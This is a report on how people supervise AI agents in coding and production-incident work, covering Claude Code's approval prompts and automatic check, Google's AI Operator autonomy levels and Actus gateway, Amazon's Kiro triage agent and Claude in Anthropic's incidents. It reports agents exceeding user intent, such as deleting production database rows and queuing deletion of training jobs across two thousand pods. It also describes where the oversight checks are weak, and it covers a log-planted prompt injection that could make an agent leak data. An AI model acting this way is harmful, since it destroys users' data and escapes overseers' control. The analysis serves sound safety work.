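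The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. Even early in a session, they refused only about 17%, and after 50 or more earlier prompts they refused about 5%. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, people who clicked through prompts quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50.

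With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is whether people would behave this way in their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful.

The catch rate was much higher in a very different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

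Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. The testers in Anthropic's study saw one bad command among many routine ones. Most of what a competent agent proposes to an on-call engineer will also be fine, so the engineer's situation is closer to that of the testers. The 13.6% figure therefore reflects common conditions rather than a fixed limit on human attention.

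The 89% needs to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since revised the check, but the 52 cases usefully complement the testers' commands because they came from actual work.

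In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people for approval. He points out that it still missed 11% of the testers' commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check stops attackers who plant instructions in what the agent reads.

### Harm in real sessions

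To study harm in real use, Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

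This comparison can't show how much harm the automatic check prevented. Users chose their own mode, and those who expected trouble may have kept manual approval on for their riskiest work. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes production changes, so users who followed that advice would have made the manual group look worse. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode, the rates would differ even if the harm did not.

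The 6.3% is still evidence against manual approval, since the prompts didn't prevent the harm in those sessions. We don't know how many harmful actions people refused in the sessions where nothing went wrong.

### Why people refuse plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

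Part of the reason may be that people know more about what they want than about how the agent should do it. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Reviewing a plan therefore involves decisions that users are still thinking about, whereas approving a command involves details they have mostly left to the agent.

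The two requests also give the reviewer different amounts of information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes tell the reviewer the most, while the usual prompt in deployed products shows a raw command on a single line. In the payment example, a line that restarts a server can look ordinary. A plan that reads "restart all fifty servers to clear their memory" gives the engineer a chance to ask why the memory filled up.

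The 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes users caught, though, because rejecting a plan is also an easy and normal way to refine it. A user may send back a safe plan because she wants a different design. People who ask for a plan are probably also more inclined to read it. No one has yet run the equivalent of the tester study with a dangerous plan.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes research by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning didn't consistently produce better plans. Some users added errors of their own, and some accepted confident but wrong suggestions, a mistake similar to that of the pilots who accepted a finished route between two storms. The paper recommends involving people during execution instead, when they can judge a specific action and its outcome.

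That advice can be consistent with the 13.6% catch rate because the two concern different kinds of step. A request to send a particular email to a particular customer is much easier to judge than the fortieth shell command of the afternoon. People can probably supervise execution well if the requests are rare and show what will happen.

This suggests that a diagnostic agent should ask for human judgement when it chooses a repair, and again before any step whose harm would be hard to undo. Suppose the agent wants to roll back the payment service on fifty servers. If it asked the engineer to approve each server, she would reach the point where the testers were catching one dangerous command in twenty. It would be better for her to decide first whether a rollback is the right repair, and then, after the first server has recovered, whether to continue with the rest.

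Approving a plan only helps if the scope of the approval is clear. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automatic check had correctly identified the danger but treated an earlier, vaguer instruction as consent. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The same problem could arise if an engineer approves "restore the payment service" and the agent decides that this includes deleting a queue of unsent payments. The agent should ask her before making any change that the plan doesn't name.

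A refusal can be just as ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the engineer rejects the agent's request to restart server twelve, her reason may be that this server is handling a large payment run, or that restarting is the wrong repair. An agent that assumes the first reason will request approval to restart server thirteen, even if she meant the second.

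People may put off decisions even when they can make them in advance. Yan let one group set standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was at work. They then approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action from the start. Having set rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test this. The groups also weren't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone.

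The agent can also decide when to ask. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Many of its questions were therefore about which approach to take, where users seem most willing to exercise judgement. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and an agent won't stop to ask when it is confident but wrong.

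### From coding sessions to outages

Interrupting an agent is a good way to supervise it if its mistakes can be undone. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they lose little if they notice a bad edit a minute late. Across almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. During an outage, noticing a mistake within a minute might still be too late, for instance if the agent has sent traffic to a server that can't handle it.

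The share of Claude Code sessions spent deploying, configuring, running or monitoring software grew from 14% in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish separate approval or interruption rates for these sessions, and its data doesn't identify people who were dealing with a live outage.

The study's closest evidence is a model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how independently agents work on different kinds of task. Routine checks of system health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while deploying fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 and 3.6. So agents appear to read from systems fairly freely and change them under closer direction, which is how one would want a diagnostic agent to start. The scores are a model's impressions of single actions, some of which may have come from tests.

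An outage could lead people to supervise an agent more closely or less. Practitioners studied by Salerno and colleagues said they adjust their oversight to the importance of the task and to time pressure, and an outage increases both. In the survey, 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights, and some interviewees ruled out access to production. An engineer whose payment service is losing money every minute may find such limits harder to keep, especially if the repair needs administrator rights.

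The automatic check has stopped at least one operational mistake. Anthropic reports that an agent in one of its own long sessions tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which the company runs its software, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The check flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic selected this single case, but a diagnostic agent could cause damage on a similar scale.

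Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The tester study suggests that an engineer will review such a change poorly if the request arrives after fifty routine ones, so a team that follows the advice also has to keep routine requests away from her.

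## Google's AI Operator and its autonomy levels

Google has begun to let an AI agent, AI Operator, repair some minor faults in its live services without prior approval, although people still approve the more serious repairs. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), a paper Google published in May 2026, describes the agent and explains how it can earn more autonomy. Google expects AI coding tools to let its developers work up to four times as fast, and it wants to handle the extra changes without spending more on operations.

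Google's AI Operator diagnoses a fault and chooses a repair, and a separate safety gateway called Actus checks the repair and carries it out on the live system. Under a policy of progressive authorization, people approve an agent's changes at first, and Google then lets the agent act alone in specific kinds of incident.

### Five levels of autonomy

Google's scale runs from L0 to L4. Software does the monitoring at every level, so the table leaves that stage out.

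| Level | Who investigates | Who approves | Who carries out the change | Who directs a repair with several steps | What Google requires first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person | Nothing |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person | Tools that monitor and investigate, and staff who use them |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person | Confidence that the agent reliably proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out |
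| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person | High precision and reliability in well-defined scenarios, and robust safety controls |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | The ability to manage a complex incident from start to finish |

At both L1 and L2, software investigates and suggests a repair, and a person decides whether to make it. L2 differs only in that the engineer no longer has to carry out the repair herself.

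The critical change is from L2 to L3, where supervision becomes passive. Google asks for much stronger evidence for this change, in proportion to the risk of unsupervised actions. At L3, people are "often notified" of what the agent does, so they may learn of a change to the system only afterwards, or not at all. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, L2 matches step five, and L3 goes past step six because the agent doesn't have to give anyone time to veto its actions.

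Google's approval gate applies at L2, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe as either a short stage in which people learn to trust the safety checks or a fallback for when a check fails. If the plan works, engineers will get few approval requests, mostly when something is abnormal. The Claude Code testers caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, so fewer requests should help engineers concentrate. But the remaining requests will be harder to judge, and the engineers will have had less practice.

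AI Operator's autonomy level depends on the task. It needs approval for critical operations (L2) but can repair minor incidents alone (L3). An agent may advance to L3 or L4 only in specific, well-bounded scenarios, after sustained and statistically significant success in tests. This restriction makes sense because an agent that restarts small jobs reliably may still be bad at rerouting a region's traffic. But Google doesn't publish the success rate it requires, the number of incidents it tests, or how it separates minor incidents from critical operations, so outsiders can't judge whether an agent is ready for more autonomy.

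*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which proposes a similar scale for network operations, is more specific about what to measure. It bases promotion on the share of incidents the agent resolves correctly without help, the time to a verified resolution, and how often people override the agent. An override rate near zero isn't necessarily a good sign, given Ghanem's argument about operators who never override a machine. The design also automatically demotes the agent in any category of incident where it fails too often within a set period. Google's engineers can withdraw L3 permission manually, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe no automatic demotion for repeated failures.

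### An incident from alert to handover

Suppose AI Operator looked after the payment service whose new version gradually fills the servers' memory. When slow payments trigger an alert, a read-only system called AI Alert intercepts it before it reaches the engineer. AI Alert spends about two minutes searching measurements, logs and recent changes, then attaches its findings to the alert with links to the sources. Google keeps this stage short because any delay prolongs the outage.

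AI Operator can use these findings, and it runs several investigations in parallel. One might look at recent releases, another at the number of customer requests, and a third at the database behind the service. The agent forms and tests hypotheses guided by examples of how experts investigated similar incidents. It can also use conventional programs that report a particular signal, and written instructions for applying a repair. For a complicated fault, it can start further agents to examine one part more closely.

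The engineer can follow each step on a screen, comment on it, or redirect the agent. She can therefore turn an autonomous-proposal workflow into a human-directed one partway through, which would let her form a judgment before the proposal arrives. Google doesn't report how often engineers do this, and at L3 there may be no one watching the screen.

After diagnosing a fault, AI Operator chooses a mitigation. According to *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026), Google's engineers have a closed set of standard mitigations, including draining traffic from a site, rolling back a release, restarting, and adding capacity. Choosing from a short list makes the agent's work easier to check, although some faults will need a repair that isn't on the list. If AI Operator chose to roll back the payment service, Google would presumably count that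 as a critical operation and ask the engineer to accept it first.

After the change, the agent waits for a preset period, then checks the alert again. It stops if the alert has cleared. If the incident continues, the agent investigates again and looks for a different repair.

A restart of the payment servers could pass this test, because the alert would clear long before their memory filled up again. At L3, the team might not look for the cause, or even know there was an incident, unless it reviews what the agent did.

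AI Operator hands over to a person immediately if it can't find the root cause or if the situation falls outside its limits. It posts its whole investigation to the incident record so that the engineer doesn't have to start from scratch. This should reduce the out-of-the-loop problem but won't remove it, because the engineer still didn't choose the steps of the investigation. She may also keep pursuing the agent's leading hypothesis, even though the agent could get no further with it.

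The second attempt also makes L3 harder to distinguish from L4. Google rates AI Operator at L2 and L3, but it plans a new repair after a failure, and Google's definition of L4 includes trying another mitigation when the first one doesn't work. This matters little at L2, because a person approves each attempt. At L3, several failed repairs in a row would amount to a complex intervention that nobody approved. A limit on consecutive attempts would prevent this.

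### The checks before a change

AI Operator can't run commands on the live system directly. It sends each request to Actus, which handles it roughly as follows:

1. Actus offers the agent a list of permitted tools, such as one that drains traffic and one that adds capacity. It filters the list to suit the situation.
2. The agent requests an action. Actus fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan.
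3. Actus performs a dry run, which predicts the result and the blast radius without changing anything.
4. It confirms that the action is meant for an incident that is still open, so an agent can't start changing a system that has no reported fault.
5. It checks for other actions in progress that might conflict with this one.
6. It scores the risk under present conditions. These include releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day and the error budget, which is how much more failure the service can have before it misses its target.
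7. If the score is high or the system is in an unusual state, Actus downgrades an L3 request to L2, stops it and asks an engineer for approval. Otherwise it makes the change and checks whether the change took effect.

Engineers can also use a control called the Red Button to pause every change that agents are making, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission across the whole company.

Google gives each agent its own identity, so the agent can't use the broad permissions of the developer who built it. An agent gets access only when it needs it. Rate limits stop an agent that keeps repeating an action. Google also requires that no single tool be able to take down production, whether a person or an agent is using it.

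The automatic downgrade is the most useful part of this design for human supervision because Actus requests approval only when conditions make an ordinary action risky. Requiring approval for every restart would overwhelm engineers with requests, and never requiring it would let the few dangerous restarts run without review. The downgrade's usefulness depends on the risk score, but Google publishes neither the formula nor how often Actus downgrades a request. If the score is too sensitive, engineers would still get too many requests. If it leaves out an important condition, a dangerous change would be treated as routine.

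None of the checks establishes that the diagnosis is right. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a simulated outage in which an agent recommended restarting a job. The engineer thought the plan looked solid and approved it, but the restart failed. After the engineer pointed the agent to the source code, it found the cause, an error in a recent configuration change. The restart did no harm, so there was no safety reason to block it, but in a real outage customers would have waited longer for a repair that worked.

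An engineer could easily mistake a safe repair for a correct one. In Google's command-line tool, a proposed mitigation can appear with a note that it has passed its safety evaluation. The note could make engineers more willing to accept the diagnosis, much as the red triangle influenced the radiologists, although no one has tested this. It would help to state next to the note that the evaluation didn't cover the diagnosis.

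The Red Button has a different weakness, which is that someone has to notice the problem before pressing it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's mistake can spread much faster than a person's. In a fast failure, the rate limits and conflict checks would probably prevent more damage than the button, because they work before anyone notices the problem.

### Why a safe drain can become dangerous

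Draining a site means telling the load balancer, the software that distributes requests, to stop sending traffic there. It is a common repair when one site is faulty, because the other sites then serve its customers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that a drain may be low-risk under normal conditions and high-risk during a regional peak.

They give no figures, but a simple hypothetical example shows why. Five equal sites can each handle 100 requests per second, and at four in the morning each receives 40. If the agent drains one site, the other four handle 50 each, which is half their capacity.

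In the evening, each site receives 85 requests per second. If the agent performs the same drain, it overloads the other four sites, which must share 425 requests per second, or about 106 each. Some requests fail, customers' devices send them again, and the load rises further, so a fault at one site now affects every site.

If *n* equal sites each run at a fraction *u* of their capacity, draining one raises the load on each of the others to *u* × *n*/(*n* − 1). The drain is safe only if *u* is at most (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 80% for five sites. Operators would want some margin below that limit, and real sites differ in size and distance from customers.

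Two drains that are each safe on their own can also be dangerous together. If each of the five sites receives 60 requests per second, draining one raises the others to 75, which they can handle. Draining a second raises the remaining three to 100 and leaves no spare capacity. Two agents responding to separate alerts at the same moment could each calculate that its own drain was safe. Actus therefore has to look for conflicting actions and limit the total number of changes, as well as check capacity. In the 2025 Google podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Medrano Llamas described the extreme case of an agent draining every data centre at once.

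Software is better suited to these calculations than a tired engineer, who might approve a drain because the same one worked before. But the engineer may know something the measurements don't show, such as that a big sale starts in ten minutes. An approval request would be more useful if it showed her the predicted load and asked whether anything was about to change it.

The risk of a rollback changes with circumstances too. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that rolling back a program is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a configuration change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect rollbacks to become riskier as AI speeds up development. If developers have made dozens of changes since the last good version, returning to it may also remove a security fix. Papapanagiotou's team would rather switch off only the faulty feature, or have AI write and release a specific patch.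 For the payment service, switching off the new cache would avoid both problems if the developers had built in a switch for it. A patch is harder to trust, because it puts new code into a service that is already failing.

### How Google tests the agent's repairs

Google compares an agent's repairs with the right ones for past incidents to find out whether the agent deserves more autonomy. Even a large company may have little usable evidence for this comparison. On Google's 2025 podcast, the software engineer Swapnil Haria gave a rough estimate that the company might have 1,000 incidents a day, and that in 99% of them nobody knew what the engineer had done to fix the problem. Logs and charts can also disappear after 20 or 30 days, so Google can't keep testing new agents on the same old incidents.

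Papapanagiotou and colleagues sort incident records into three grades. Bronze records come from automatic rules of thumb. Silver records also come from a program, but Google sets a minimum quality and measures the program's reliability against gold records, which experts have verified. Google regularly selects a varied sample of incidents for experts to review, so that the gold records don't cover only the most common faults.

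Errors in the test records can make an agent look worse or better than it is. If an agent chooses the right repair in 95% of incidents, and the records are wrong 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, the agent will match only about 86% of the records. Overestimating the agent is more dangerous, and this happens when the agent and the labelling program make the same mistakes, such as blaming the latest release whenever the evidence is unclear. Google can use the gold records to estimate how far the measured success rate is from the true one.

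Google tests the agent every night on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the agent's reasoning and tool use against what experts did. A conventional program then scores the final repair and gives credit only for an exact match. An agent that proposes only to "roll back" gets no credit, because the answer must name the right program and version. This strictness is justified because rolling back the wrong program could cause a second outage.

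Google reports the results as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's proposed repairs that are correct, and recall is the share of all incidents for which it finds the correct repair. If an agent faces 100 incidents, proposes repairs for 50 and gets 48 right, its precision is 96% and its recall is 48%. It could still be a good candidate for L3 if it hands the other 50 incidents to people, because a wrong repair may cause new damage, which is worse than the delay from a missed one.

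Exact matching treats the recorded human repair as the ideal, even when a different repair would have been better. If an engineer restarted the payment servers when a rollback would have been better, an agent that proposes the rollback will score zero, while an agent that repeats the engineer's mistake could get full marks. Expert reviewers might correct some of these records, but only if they check whether the repair was a good one as well as whether it happened.

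Even describing a repair consistently took some work. Haria's team first used "escalate" to mean passing a problem to another service's engineers. Google's incident software already used the word differently, so some people thought the agent was trying to raise the incident's severity. The team switched to "delegate". Such misunderstandings would make an exact-match test meaningless, and would be more serious if an agent acted on them.

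To collect more gold records, Google asks engineers to label the repair as soon as they declare an incident mitigated. Software suggests which repair the engineer applied, and she accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. This takes almost no extra time and could relieve the shortage that Haria described, but it also invites automation bias. Labeling is easier than diagnosis because the engineer knows what she did, but if she tried three repairs, she may be less sure which one ended the outage. If she accepts a wrong suggestion, the mistake enters the records that Google uses to judge all the others. Google could measure this bias by having a second engineer label some incidents without seeing the suggestion.

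The most detailed records may also cover the wrong incidents. According to Haria, Google writes postmortems (detailed reviews of what went wrong) for large incidents, while AI Operator acts alone on minor ones. Google has since built a system that reconstructs an engineer's actions from chat messages, notes and commands. It could provide detailed records of smaller incidents, but may miss steps that don't appear in any of those sources.

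The model that grades AI Operator's reasoning may also not be independent of it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues insist that when AI writes code, a strictly separate AI must test it so that the two don't share blind spots, but they describe no equivalent separation between AI Operator and its grading model. The exact-match score for the final repair doesn't depend on the grading model, so it is the better basis for promotion.

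### Faster repairs with a person in charge

Google gives two figures for how much AI shortens mean time to mitigation, the average time it takes to stop harm to users. Both figures come from L1 tools that help engineers investigate, not from AI Operator.

The first tool, Incident Hypothesis, searches logs, measurements, instructions and similar past incidents. It then shows the engineer one likely cause and suggests how to verify it. In an A/B test, the mean time to mitigation was 10% lower with the tool than without it.

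A/B testing is a good method because random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had easier incidents. But Google doesn't report how it assigned the incidents, how many there were or how uncertain the 10% is. A few very long outages can change an average considerably. The result also doesn't show how often the tool suggested a wrong cause or what happened when it did.

The missing information matters because the tool presents a single lead, and engineers may treat it as the default, as some of the pilots did with a suggested route. The A/B test suggests that the tool's hypotheses save engineers more time on average than the wrong ones waste. Wrong hypotheses could still make a few unusual incidents much longer, and a team that runs critical services might care more about those incidents than about the average time saved.

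The other figure is for Investigation Dashboards, which assemble the most relevant charts and evidence for each incident. They also run automated checks from a collection of more than a hundred written by Google's product teams. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a roughly 44% reduction in mean time to mitigation for "supported incidents", but they don't say what they compared these incidents with.

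If the 44% comes from comparing incidents with and without dashboards, the dashboards may account for only part of the gain, because teams probably write automated checks for faults they already understand, and those would be quicker to repair anyway. If it comes from comparing times before and after the dashboards were introduced, other improvements over the same period could have contributed. The dashboards also let engineers launch some repairs directly, so part of the gain may come from faster execution rather than better diagnosis. The 44% therefore doesn't show that dashboards work four times as well as hypotheses.

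Anomaly detection in the dashboards almost tripled the number of findings (a 195% increase). Google doesn't say how many of the extra findings were relevant. They could reveal the cause sooner, or give the engineer more false leads to rule out.

Despite these doubts, the figures are encouraging for teams that want to keep people in charge. An engineer can use a hypothesis or a dashboard without letting an agent change anything, so a company could get some of the time savings before deciding whether to trust an agent with repairs.

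### What is known about autonomous repairs

There is much less evidence about repairs that AI Operator makes alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the agent has "successfully run across thousands of incidents", but they give no error rate, and "run" might mean only that the agent completed an investigation. They describe one incident that it diagnosed and repaired correctly and another in which it identified the wrong cause and failed to repair the fault. After the failure, the grading model wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

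A count of incidents also means little unless the reader knows how many the agent could have handled. At Haria's rough figure of 1,000 incidents a day, 5,000 incidents would be about five days' worth. To judge the agent's safety, an outsider would need to know how many L3 changes there were, how many were wrong, and how many made an outage worse. It would also help to know what share of L2 proposals engineers refused, especially for each type of repair.

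Google's statements leave it unclear how much the agent does at L3. In Google's podcast episode *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, which the directory CastFox dates to 26 May 2026, the company's head of site reliability encouraged broad use of agents for investigation. For changes to production, he said, "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point", and he described the permitted types of change as fairly limited. Two days later, in a post that announced the paper *AI in SRE* and shares its title, Malesevic and Heiser wrote that agents mitigate some issues autonomously.

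Zelesko may have left out a few minor exceptions to the general rule, or he may have recorded the interview before those exceptions existed. Either explanation suggests that L3 was still rare in May. On the 2025 podcast, Medrano Llamas said all of Google's agents needed human verification before acting, and in January 2026 he and Carlesso still described human confirmation as necessary, though they expected this to change. Google therefore had at most a few months' experience of letting these agents make repairs alone when it published the paper.

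Google is also reporting on itself, and because it sells some of the AI products its agents run on, it has a commercial reason to emphasise successes. No outside researcher has published a check of these results. Other companies can still copy the dry run or the conflict check and test it on their own systems, but they can't use Google's account to estimate how often an autonomous repair will go wrong.

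Malesevic and Heiser require every agent to have an automated or manual backup, and they want continuity plans to cover AI failures. A manual backup will help in an outage only if an engineer still knows how to use it, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills artificially.

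## Two on-call teams that use agents differently

Engineers keep more of their manual skill when they still do more of the investigating. Amazon's Kiro team, which runs the servers behind the Kiro coding tool, uses an autonomous-proposal workflow with active supervision. An agent investigates each ticket alone and posts a diagnosis for an engineer to act on. The work is mostly human-directed on the Anthropic team that keeps the company's Claude models available, where engineers ask Claude questions during an incident and correct it as they go.

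### A diagnosis in thirteen and a half minutes

Somarouthu (2026), one of the developers on the team, describes the Amazon system in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. Kiro passes its customers' requests to AI models from several companies, in several regions, each with its own alarms. If a model becomes less available, the reason may be a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad release or a badly set alarm. The evidence for each is in a different place and requires a different query language.

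At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because one model's answers were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a program that watches the ticket queue started an agent to investigate it. The agent measured the fault, classified it, ruled out explanations and posted its findings 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. It reported that customers were affected, recommended a next step and linked each claim to the query behind it.

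The diagnosis left two possible causes, a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity. Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but this overstates the result, because extra capacity doesn't repair a bug. The on-call engineer replied with one sentence, which Somarouthu gives as either "file the escalation" or "address the production bug". Leaving the choice to a person was right if the evidence didn't settle it. But that choice was the hardest part of the diagnosis, and the engineer had to make it in the middle of the night from a summary of the agent's investigation.

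The agent had done better a week earlier, when an alarm on another new model seemed to show a capacity shortage across the whole model. It matched each error to the record of where its request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the team's isolated groups of servers, called cells. This pointed to uneven quotas between cells and exposed a hidden bug in software that Kiro depends on. The other cells reportedly had no errors, which leaves 3.5% unexplained, perhaps because some errors had no routing record. An engineer could have done the same analysis, but probably not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

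The 2:33 investigation was typical in length. The team's agent runs about 250 investigations in a representative month, each working unattended for a median of 13.6 minutes. That is fast for a full diagnosis, but during a total outage an engineer shouldn't wait for the findings before trying to restore service. Google gives its alert-reading agent about two minutes.

### The playbooks and the limits on the agent

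The agent's instructions include 107 playbooks, which the team calls skills, each a text file on how to investigate one kind of situation. The agent starts with only an index of them and opens the full playbook that matches the ticket. According to Somarouthu, putting everything into the opening instructions fails at about the tenth playbook, because advice about alarms that haven't fired crowds out the rest. The agent can also search an archive of hundreds of past investigations.

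A playbook for the payment service might have the agent compare memory use on the old and new versions before concluding that traffic is the cause. Every investigation would then include the check an experienced engineer would make first. The weak point is matching the ticket to the right playbook. If the agent opens the one for traffic surges, it may carefully investigate the wrong fault.

When a judgment remains ambiguous, the agent asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

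The team keeps these things for people:

- changing anything in its AWS accounts (AWS is Amazon's cloud business), where the agent has read-only access;
- deciding what to do about a diagnosis, such as whether to escalate it or work on a bug;
- reviewing the playbooks that the agent drafts;
- writing the agent's operating rules, which engineers review as they would program code.

Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and Somarouthu notes that the team can put the rest behind a gate. But that percentage is a poor measure of the harm the agent could do. The agent also posts on tickets, corrects documentation that misled it and files tickets with other teams. A shared tracker ensures that ten agents looking at the same incident file only one ticket between them, but a single mistaken ticket could still wake an engineer on another team.

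Reading carries some risk too. The conference slides *AI Agents for Incident Response* (Budichenko, 2026) describe an attacker who gets a malicious instruction written into an application's logs. An agent that reads the logs during an incident might follow the instruction and leak passwords or customer data. Read-only access would stop the agent from deleting a server, but it might not prevent a leak, which can't be undone.

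The limits come from the team's settings, since the tool itself can do much more. On its DevOps blog, AWS shows customers how to run the same command-line program unattended on a repair plan, with permission to write files and run shell commands. Amazon sells Kiro and published the team's account on the product's website. It also had a reputation to repair after a newspaper report blamed Kiro for outages. Amazon disputed that report, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* describes. The team's description of how the system works is probably reliable, but Amazon would naturally choose a successful investigation as its main example.

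### Lessons that nobody had written

When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every later session. The team has accumulated hundreds of corrections over thousands of runs. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent also drafts a new playbook or an addition to an old one. The step of comparing cells was added to the rate-limit playbook this way, the night of the incident.

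This process once stored the wrong text because it accepted whatever was pending when a session ended. An interrupted session could save a raw ticket comment as though an engineer had written it as a correction, and later sessions then learned from it. The team now checks each lesson's format before storing it, and a nightly job removes bad entries.

In the payment example, a colleague might have commented on an old ticket that checkout traffic was up because of a sale. If the system saved that as a lesson, the agent could blame a sale the next time repeated requests piled up, and the engineer reading its diagnosis would not know where the explanation came from. A format check stops a stray comment but lets through a wrong correction that is properly formatted. It would help if each diagnosis came with a list of the stored lessons that shaped it, and if engineers reviewed lessons as they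 already review playbooks.

### Claude in Anthropic's incidents

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference, Palcuie gave a less confident account of a similar tool. He is a reliability engineer at Anthropic and used to do the same job at Google. Since January 2026 he has turned to Claude before his monitoring dashboards, but he says it does not fix Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic sells Claude, so he had no commercial reason to play down what it can do.

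He divides incident response into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. He calls Claude superhuman at observing because it can query many sources at once, writes queries with almost no mistakes and doesn't tire after reading thousands of lines of logs.

On New Year's Eve, a Claude model began returning server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. He had already written a file explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and a shared company file listed where Claude could find the data. Within seconds, Claude traced the errors to a fault in image processing. It then read some of the failing requests, noticed that each contained exactly 22 images, and found about 200 accounts sending the same thing. Those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000, most of which had never sent a request, and Claude concluded that this was fraud.

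He said he would have looked only at the errors and passed them to another team as a bug. He directed this investigation by starting it and supplying the background, but Claude found the more important question.

In another incident, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and hadn't trained for on-call work had Claude read the logs of some crashing programs. Claude identified the file, the line and the error message before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

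### Correlation mistaken for cause

Claude did much worse at explaining a fault that Anthropic sees often. A language model produces text piece by piece, and its servers save intermediate results in a store called the KV cache so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new piece. If the servers lose this cache, they have to process many conversations again, and they may not have enough spare computing power.

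Palcuie's chart of such an incident shows requests roughly doubling when errors appear, and both later falling together. The lost cache caused the extra load, but each time Palcuie asked, Claude concluded that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. The repeated requests in the payment example could be misread in the same way.

He corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He said a note in its instructions file fixes the problem for this fault, but Claude will keep confusing correlation with cause in the other 99 situations. This directly challenges the Kiro team's hope that stored corrections keep improving the agent. A correction such as "check the cache before adding servers" helps when the same fault returns, but it doesn't teach the agent to check in general whether a rise in traffic came before the fault or resulted from it.

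The Kiro agent got past a misleading first impression when it compared cells, so the mistake isn't inevitable. Palcuie gave his talk in March and Amazon published its account in August, so newer models may explain part of the difference. One success and one recurring failure can't show how often either agent gets causes right. Palcuie doubts that benchmarks settle that question when they present each incident as a tidy prompt.

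Claude can make the same error with recent changes to a system. Anthropic keeps a selected record of releases and settings changes, and Claude can quickly list those made just before an incident. But it tends to announce that it has found the root cause when it has found three possible causes. If a change is easy to undo, Palcuie recommends undoing it and seeing whether the number of errors falls.

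Rolling back the payment service is a better test than looking at the chart again, but it can also mislead. The rollback restarts the servers and empties their memory, so latency would improve for a while even if the release were harmless. Restarting one server on the new version while rolling back another would separate the effect of the release from the effect of the restart, if someone watches both servers for long enough.

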